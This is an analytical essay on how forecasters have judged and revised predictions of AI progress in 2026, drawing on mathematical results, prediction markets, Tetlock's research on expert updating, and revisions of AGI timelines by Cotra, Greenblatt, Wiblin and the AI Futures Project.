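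This is hard to explain just by saying the problems were easy. Mathematicians would have had to overlook dozens of easy problems among the ones they discussed most, and then AI would have had to find them all at once. A large increase in AI's strength explains the timing much better. But the 32 solved problems are likely to be easier than the 68 that remain, so solving them quickly doesn't mean that the rest will be solved at the same pace.

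AI's success is also hard to explain away as mainly skill at finding counterexamples, since these make up a minority of its results. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying enough possibilities. Two of the best-known results earlier in 2026 were of this kind. OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May, and Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. But djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar among the 372 problems on which OpenAI announced progress on 6 October, where *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%.

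Forecasters also need to know how often AI fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that the company described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 6% of those attempted. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so 6% is not as poor a result as it would be on an exam. In the four-case example, about six failures cancel one success, but the ratio would be quite different for problems on which even a strong AI would usually fail.

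Companies rarely publish their failures. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and they responded by testing five AI systems on a fixed list of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. Those scores date from August and September 2026, before the largest results, but they show how much a forecaster who read only announcements could have overrated the public models.

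### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. Most experts believe P differs from NP, meaning no quick method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

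Aaronson and Fortnow have both followed the problem for decades and seen the same AI results. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Eight days later, Fortnow repeated his old prediction that he won't see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

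Two results particularly impressed Aaronson. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is a version of the P versus NP problem restricted to calculations built from addition and multiplication, and researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the full problem. The next day, OpenAI proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large grids of numbers. Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P differs from NP.

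Aaronson's reaction to the multiplication result is ambiguous in the same way as the Riemann case. If the multiplication problem and P versus NP are about equally hard, AI may be nearly strong enough for P versus NP. But the multiplication problem may have been far easier than he thought, and P versus NP could still be a long way off. Aaronson leans towards the first reading. The VP proofs give him some support, because AI has now done two things that he and his colleagues would have considered steps towards the main result.

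Fortnow thinks the remaining distance is much greater. Proving that P differs from NP requires showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good way to do that. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon. The recent proofs weaken this argument but don't refute it. Like a proof that P differs from NP, they rule out infinitely many methods, but only methods of a restricted kind. As Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the VP proofs took a more direct route than the research programme experts had built for the question. The lack of a promising human approach was therefore a poor guide to what AI could do there.

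Fortnow's own record also counts against his confidence. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except on P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Fortnow would then have to be confident that human mathematicians would also fail to solve the problem for centuries.

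Neither man gave a probability or a date, which makes their forecasts hard to score. Fortnow's prediction can't be confirmed while he is alive, though a proof could refute it tomorrow. Aaronson said he had no idea whether the proof would come the next day or in a year.

Aaronson did put numbers on a separate question, whether P differs from NP. He was 97% sure that it does until October, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how slow certain problems are to solve. That lowered his confidence to 95%, and the VP proofs raised it to 96%. These results hardly changed his confidence that P differs from NP, though they transformed his view of when a proof might come.

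### A jump in the market

Real-money prediction markets moved even faster than Aaronson. Within a week, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%. Moving from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Traders who trusted the 5% price should have assigned at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 50%.

Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he thinks the original 5% was too low. If so, only part of the rise was a response to the week's news, and the rest corrected an old mistake. He has no strong view on whether the new price for 2028 is right.

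Mowshowitz is more critical of the prices for other dates. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within the 37 days left in 2026, which he considers possible but too high. The same chance in every 37-day period would add up to about 85% by the end of 2027, far above 50%. Traders could defend the short-term price if they suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to publish it, a possibility Claude overlooked in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz thinks the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

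## How do forecasters respond to surprise, and which corrections help?

People usually revise their beliefs in the right direction after a surprise, but often by the wrong amount. Political experts revised theirs too little after their predictions failed, while traders who bet on P versus NP probably revised theirs too much after one week of news. Of the several corrections AI forecasters have tried after past surprises, extending measured trends further has the most support, but the evidence is limited because hardly anyone has kept an uncorrected forecast for comparison.

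### How far experts move after a failed prediction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that the experts rated the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience but barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

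Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. Before anyone knew the outcome, each expert stated how confident she was in her view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if she was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. An expert who is 80% confident in her view should drop to 57% after an event that had a 20% chance of happening if her view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is.

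Real experts moved much less. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, moved about 59% of the required amount, while "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19%. In the example, a fox would end up about 67% confident and a hedgehog 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just done badly.

Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* suggests one reason is that experts neglected how likely the event was if they were wrong. When an event happens that an expert gave a 20% chance, it can look like ordinary bad luck. It counts against her view only because her rival gave it a 60% chance.

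The experts also defended their failed predictions. Some said that the event they predicted had nearly happened, and others that only the timing was off. These defences are sometimes true. A forecaster who expected the new battery in December was only slightly wrong if it goes on sale in January. But unless enthusiasts say beforehand how late is too late, they can use the timing excuse indefinitely, as someone could for Hinton's prediction about radiologists. And a forecaster who takes credit for near misses should also take less credit for predictions that only just came true.

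Hindsight bias can keep forecasters from seeing that they have an error to defend. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, though foxes did this less.

### Weak and strong evidence

The forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's study had the opposite problem, since their probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied how people respond to signals of known reliability about which of two possibilities is true. People moved too far after signals that were right less than 64% of the time, and not far enough after more reliable ones. For someone who starts at 50%, the pattern fits this formula:

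inferred log odds = 0.88 × (correct log odds)^0.76

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under this formula, a person who starts at 50% moves to about 56.5% after a signal that is right 55% of the time, though she should move only to 55%. After a signal that is right 90% of the time, she moves to about 83%, though she should move to 90%.

When people could pay for signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. They particularly undervalued seeing several strong signals. People who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning erred more in both directions.

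A single product demonstration is usually weak evidence about a forecaster's reliability, while a complete list of scored forecasts can be strong evidence. When four of ten developments arrived, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate was 22. If the forecaster followed the formula, she would treat that ratio as about 8, and her next forecast would be 24% instead of 31%. She might also overreact to weak evidence, such as a new video of a laundry robot. The comparison is only suggestive, because people in the experiments knew how reliable each signal was, and a forecaster watching a video does not.

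### The expert panel between 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how a large group responded to a year of fast progress, because it asked many of the same people the same question twice. Panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century) and agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average forecasts of the people who answered both times.

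| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. One level separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds a good deal. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which brought them roughly to where the experts had started.

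These numbers can't show whether the panel moved too little. Nobody asked the panellists in 2025 what they would conclude if AI improved quickly over the next nine months, so, unlike with Tetlock's experts, there are no earlier answers from which to work out how far they should have moved. A panellist could also reasonably think that better test scores in 2026 are weak evidence of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

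The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to judge. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best AI had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

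The panellists' answers to another question suggest that their mistake was to extend the trend for a few months and then expect it to slow sharply, much as the International Energy Agency did in its outlooks for solar power. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median superforecaster expected this only by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

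### Cotra's revisions in 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 50% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, could manage tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Progress might have sped up recently, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with roughly a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

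In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra had evidence beyond the new measurement. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Her response would have been an overreaction if she had relied only on the measurement, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because METR has few tasks long enough to test the latest models.

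The size of her revision also depends on which trend she extended. A 12-hour time horizon grows to about 32 hours in ten months if it doubles every seven months, and to almost 90 hours if it doubles every 3.5 months, roughly the rate in 2025. So most of Cotra's change came from accepting that the faster trend would last. Her new forecast may be impossible to score, because she doubts that METR can write enough long tasks to measure a 100-hour time horizon.

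In August, Cotra reviewed ten other January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence. In each of five subjects, she had given AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. AI had already solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might. It had probably also made a simple story-based game. It had not yet made a coherent four-minute film, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

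AI had clearly not done four of the five harder tasks, such as planning a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth was to write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had found proofs that might be good enough, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra decided that AI had beaten this forecast "in spirit".

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the successes she counted are weak evidence that her forecasts were too low. Her probabilities implied that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At a steady pace, it would have done about three by mid-August, and she counted about four.

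She chose not to raise her probabilities for more extreme developments just because the easier ones had come early. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so they were a poor guide to work that is harder to specify.

### When a second surprise means more

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, went through a similar change in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

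Greenblatt didn't change his mind much when Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did better than he expected. Progress is uneven, so some models will bring large jumps even if the trend stays the same. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too, which was harder to dismiss as a single lucky jump.

Suppose he had started with a 10% chance that progress had sped up, and that a surprisingly good model was three times as likely if it had than if it hadn't. The first surprise would raise his probability to 25% and the second to 50%. Both are equally strong evidence, but the second moves him further because he starts from a less extreme probability. The second surprise would move him less if the models shared a cause. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came from the same company ten weeks apart, so they probably did.

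Greenblatt also found a specific mistake in his thinking. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's if they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He now thought the factor was about 20, and possibly more than 100. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep fixing its work until it passes them, so its mistakes do little lasting harm. He therefore sharply raised his forecasts for this kind of software. He remained more doubtful about work that takes good judgement, because he had seen AI make poor decisions in research projects and thought it was improving more slowly there.

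### Two bets against AI

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030, AI working without human help would still be unable to write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance of succeeding. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026. AI had not yet written such a paper, but OpenAI's latest results convinced him that it would soon.

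Litt had expected slower progress, and he was also wrong about how it would happen. He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, AI became extremely good at a small part of what mathematicians do, and its strengths made up for human skills that it still lacked. In an earlier essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he admits that he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

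The forecaster Robert de Neufville made much the same mistake about his own profession. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close. He had thought forecasting depended on judgement that people acquire by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis, whereas AI does have time. Both he and Litt correctly noticed an ability that AI lacked, but wrongly assumed the task required it.

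The economist Bryan Caplan relied on a base rate, estimating in *ai bet* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. After ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm exam, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of his six latest exams by January 2029. About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A.

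Caplan had expected AI to reach a C on his midterm that year and a B in three years, but GPT-4 got an A. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He didn't concede his bet, but he put his chance of winning at only 10–15%. He first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers during training, which could be tested. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 then got another A, with 74 out of 90, on an exam from a different course.

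His general base rate could still be right, since a rate of 95% allows for one exception in twenty. His mistake was relying on it so heavily for a narrow question about exams when he could have looked at how quickly earlier language models had improved on similar tests.

### Five ways to correct a forecast

The same errors can seem to support opposite corrections. In 2022, a commenter on Eli Lifland's review of Steinhardt's contest argued that because AI had progressed faster than forecast, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than people expected. The commenter also argued that because detailed reasoning about AI had failed, forecasters should rely more on the "outside view", meaning general rates of technological progress.

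The commenter's rough collection of past technical challenges suggested a wait of about 35 years, until 2057. Lifland's median was about 2050, so the outside view alone would have made his forecast later. The commenter thought fast progress in machine learning justified a date earlier than 2057, but Lifland replied that a few results shouldn't change anyone's forecast much. He cited an analysis of Metaculus that had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with users expecting more progress than had occurred.

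Forecasters can have the same problem with a single number. The table applies five common corrections to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, using what she could have known at the time.

| Correction | Effect on the 24-hour forecast |
|---|---|
| Shift it in the direction of past errors | Lower, since most of her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been too high |
| Double the width of the range | Still 24, but with a 20% chance of less than 9 hours and a 20% chance of more than 67 |
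| Use a broader reference class (all progress since 2019) | Just under 20 |
| Extend the faster trend of 2025 | About 50 |
| Follow people who scored better | Little change, since only two of AI Digest's 421 forecasters had beaten her |

**Shifting forecasts in the direction of past errors** works when the next questions resemble the old ones and the forecaster hasn't already adjusted. It helped the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on the MATH benchmark, though they didn't shift far enough. But when Eva and Winkler tested this correction on economic forecasts, it usually made them worse. It can also go wrong with AI. Correcting for her errors in 2025 would have led Cotra to lower a forecast that she soon wanted to quadruple.

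**Widening the range** protects against large surprises even when the forecaster doesn't know their direction. If Cotra's January range followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave less than a 1% chance of a time horizon above 100 hours. Doubling the range's width on that scale would have raised that chance to 11%, but it would also have given a 9% chance of ending the year below five hours, a level AI had already reached. She would have done better to widen only the upper side.

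Widening a range also makes a forecast less accurate if the range was already wide enough. AI Digest's forecasters had little reason to widen theirs, because 77% of their 80% ranges contained the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is moving the probability towards 50%. Someone who does this for every strange technology will overestimate the chances of the many that never arrive.

**Moving to a broader reference class** helps a forecaster who has trusted a detailed story too much. It can't help someone like Caplan, who started from a very broad class and needed a narrower one. It can also discard good information. Metaculus users' forecasts about AI did somewhat better than a simple base rate, so switching to that base rate would have reduced their accuracy.

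**Extending measured trends further** has the best record. Collins notes that in Tetlock's study, even simple rules that continued the recent past beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by far more. In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet on AI against Caplan and Litt, had lost an earlier bet that AI would progress more slowly. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them explained that he hadn't realised past trends already implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

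Todd says his forecasts have improved since he stopped hedging between the old trend and the faster one. He forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, about twice what most panellists expected, and this seemed on track in October. This is encouraging, but he was assessing a few of his own forecasts. AI also kept improving quickly during this period, so anyone who raised their forecasts for any reason would have done better.

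The main difficulty is choosing which trend to extrapolate. In January, Cotra got less than 20 hours from the long-run trend and about 50 from the recent one, so this choice mattered more than anything else in the forecast. A short trend may come from a burst of easy gains, which is why Greenblatt had expected progress to slow slightly in 2026. Test scores also have to level off as they approach 100%, which may be why AI Digest's forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified.

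**Giving more weight to people who scored better** is sensible if they earned their scores on many separate questions of the same kind. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before he bet on AI, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each bet would have only an 8% chance of winning 24 in a row. The record was strong evidence that Caplan chose his bets well, but little evidence that he could forecast progress in language models. Specialists in the 2022 tournament similarly did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. When nearly all the results come from a few years of rapid progress, this correction also tends to favour whoever was most optimistic, whether or not they understood why progress was fast.

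Steinhardt registered forecasts after a large surprise, and they are among the few such forecasts that others can check. His forecasts for MATH and MMLU in the second year of his contest showed no clear bias in either direction. But he didn't publish what he would have forecast without the first year's lesson, so nobody can tell how much the lesson helped.

### A procedure for the next list

A forecaster can avoid that gap in the evidence by deciding how she will learn from her results before she has them.

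1. **Record every forecast.** She writes down each technology she considers, including those she dismisses in a sentence, with a probability, a deadline and her main reason for doubt. She also notes where the question came from, since a list of products that are nearly ready will have more arrivals than a list of strange ideas.

2. **Score arrivals and non-arrivals.** On each deadline, she scores everything that was due and copies her original probability from the record, not from memory. She groups results that share a cause, so that one new chip or one language model doesn't count as five separate surprises. She also keeps benchmarks, products and effects on jobs apart, because her errors may run in different directions.

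3. **Name in advance what would change her mind.** She finds someone who disagrees with her, and both say how likely each result is on their own view. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "reputational bets" of this kind. If she gives each of ten developments a 10% chance and her rival gives each 40%, they can agree in January how far each arrival or non-arrival will shift the odds between their views. Neither can then decide in December that the results were only a matter of timing.

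4. **Test one correction at a time.** She writes the corrected forecast beside the original on each new list and scores both. If she changes her trend, her range and her reference class all at once, she won't know which change helped. She switches to the corrected forecasts only after they have done better on several lists, and keeps recording the originals in case the correction stops working.

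## Should surprise at recent AI progress change forecasts of AGI and its dangers?

A forecaster who underestimated recent AI progress should usually expect AGI sooner than she did before. How much sooner, and whether she should also change her forecasts for the economy and for catastrophe, depends on how much each forecast relied on the belief that turned out to be wrong.

People often treat four separate forecasts as one: when AI will gain a particular ability, when AGI will arrive, how much AI will change the economy, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Only forecasts of particular abilities have many results to score. Errors in those forecasts are relevant to the other three only if they carry over from abilities to AGI, the economy and catastrophe, and that link can fail at any step. For example, the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration largely agreed on how capable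 AI would become by 2100 but not on how dangerous it would be.

### How much of an error carries over

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 20 years, but a set of AI milestones has arrived in 70% of the time she predicted. If the cause of her error on the milestones applies equally to AGI, she should shorten her AGI forecast in the same proportion, to 14 years. If the remaining obstacle to AGI is unrelated to the milestones, she should keep her forecast at 20 years.

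Most cases lie between these extremes. A simple way to describe them is:

new wait = old wait × 0.7^t

Here t is the transfer, the share of the error that carries over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If t is 0.5, the new wait is 16.7 years. Using t as an exponent puts the correction on a logarithmic scale, so applying half the correction twice shortens the wait from 20 years to 16.7 and then to 14, the same result as applying the full correction once.

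She can also get about 17 years by dividing up the wait. If she allotted ten of her 20 years to problems like those in the milestones and the other ten to something else, the new wait is 10 × 0.7 + 10, or 17 years. This method is more useful because she has to say what the other ten years are for.

The figure of 70% of the expected time is realistic. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, which means they took 67–77% of the expected time. Forecasters calculating their own figure should also count the milestones that haven't arrived yet.

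Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses a version of this method. He writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move those events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%, which would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027.

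Stretching the whole scenario by one factor assumes that its late events will fall behind schedule by the same proportion as its early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this themselves. They expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which would delay the final stages, although AI that does research could speed them up.

### The case for strong transfer

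The main argument for strong transfer is based on how companies train AI to do mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to success. This method needs only an automatic check. In a statement on the Riemann proof that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the method should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

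If Yudkowsky is right, AI research is the most important field for the skill to carry over to, because AI that improves AI (recursive self-improvement) could speed up progress in every other field.

Häggström reached a similar conclusion two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. He pointed out that AI had advanced enormously over the past year in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which all have much in common with AI research. He thinks AI may be good enough to start recursive self-improvement within months.

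In all these fields, a program can also check the work. AI would have advanced in the same fields if it were improving only at tasks that a program can check. Its progress there is therefore weak evidence about the parts of AI research that are hard to check, such as deciding which question is worth a year of work.

In March 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then working on AI governance for the US government, wrote that the world was at about the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021 (quoted in Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). He presumably meant that AI had advanced faster than in nine out of ten of the futures he had considered. He added that no strong quantitative indicator still showed that transformative AI was far off, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

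A one-in-ten outcome is poor evidence that Christiano's old forecasts were biased, and he didn't say they were. He said he had lost his evidence against an early date. Losing that evidence should raise the probability of AGI within a few years, but it isn't positive evidence that AGI will arrive then. Christiano described forecasters as "flying blind".

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the strongest case against early AGI is that most jobs are much messier than mathematics or coding. The head of a company has to decide what deserves attention, deal with odd problems, and wait months or years to see the results of a decision. AI companies can't easily train AI on such work, because no program can quickly check whether it went well.

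His 2026 review compares tests ranging from tidy to messy. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By the following summer, graders preferred the human's answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were also AI systems.

AI does much worse when it has to run a business or complete a long project. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so Wiblin counts opening the café at all as a partial success. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in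 which each task represents a month of office work, Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

AI scores low on messy work, and forecasters need to know whether that gap is closing. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which AI runs a vending machine, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Its creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. If the models' results kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach that level in about nine months. But running a simulated vending machine is less messy than running a real shop. Wiblin thinks AI is probably improving more slowly on messy tasks in general, though he says no existing test can properly compare progress on messy and tidy tasks.

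Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more confident that the gap is growing. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This test is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a café is, but a single measurement can't show that the gap has widened. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

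Cotra's own forecasts hint that surprise at progress in one area may be of little use in correcting forecasts in others. In August 2026 she found that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and a bit ahead at playing and designing games, but roughly where she expected in making videos and organising events. Correcting all her forecasts by the error in mathematics would have made those about parties and weddings worse. She had only two tasks in each subject, so the pattern could easily change by the end of the year.

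Besides having chosen easily specified milestones, Cotra had another reason not to mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme ones, such as an AI company being better off losing its human technical staff than its AI agents. People whose views she respects had told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. If they were right about her long-range predictions, the early milestones may only have cancelled out a downward correction she hadn't made. Still, she wrote that nothing in 2026 had ruled out AI beginning to rapidly improve itself that year.

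### Wiblin's open questions

Wiblin traces most of the disagreement about AGI dates to four questions that recent results haven't answered.

- **How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?** It might need the insight of the best human researchers, or it might manage with a huge number of fast but ordinary ones.
- **Are any essential abilities still missing?** Wiblin's candidates include learning from a few examples and having truly original ideas. Current training methods may be bad at producing them.
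- **How much does training on checkable tasks improve other work?** If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough. If it helps little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager.
- **What happens after AI takes over AI research?** Researchers need computer chips to run experiments, so a shortage of chips could limit progress even with unlimited staff. Wiblin thinks research might go twice as fast, or twenty times.

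In the worked example, these questions are about the ten years the forecaster set aside for "something else". A proof of a famous theorem is mainly evidence about whether AI can have original ideas. When Wiblin recorded his review in July, he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so most mathematical results shouldn't change his views much. He made an exception for a sudden flash of insight, which he had never seen an AI have. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof may describe such flashes. He says Claude made tens of suggestions that left him in awe, including one he thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

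Wiblin's review also shows that an impressive result isn't always a surprising one. He found it remarkable that METR's time horizons had kept doubling about every four months, but he had expected it, so he didn't change his forecast. Two other developments did move his date for AGI earlier: AI companies' revenue, and useful AI agents, which arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed. AI's poor results in business were a reason to move the date later. Overall, he moved it about one year earlier. In January he had thought that fully automated AI research began to look plausible by 2029 or 2030, and in July he changed that to 2028.

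### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published its forecasts often enough for others to follow each change. It mainly forecasts milestones on the way to AGI. One is the "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group moved its forecasts later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a milestone slightly harder than an automated coder. By the end of the year, his median for an automated coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Progress was well behind the scenario, and the group has since concluded that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it had assumed.

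The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both had expected time horizons to double every 5.5 months, but they revised this to 4 to 4.5 months after seeing newer measurements. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone would bring his date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total change.

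Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They felt somewhat more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

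Small differences in those inputs can move the forecast by about a year. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI made them 20 times as fast. On those estimates, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' unaided speed in about 21 months, reaching the threshold in spring 2028. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast, and their survey answers implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures move the date to early 2027.

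In November METR published a much more surprising estimate, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

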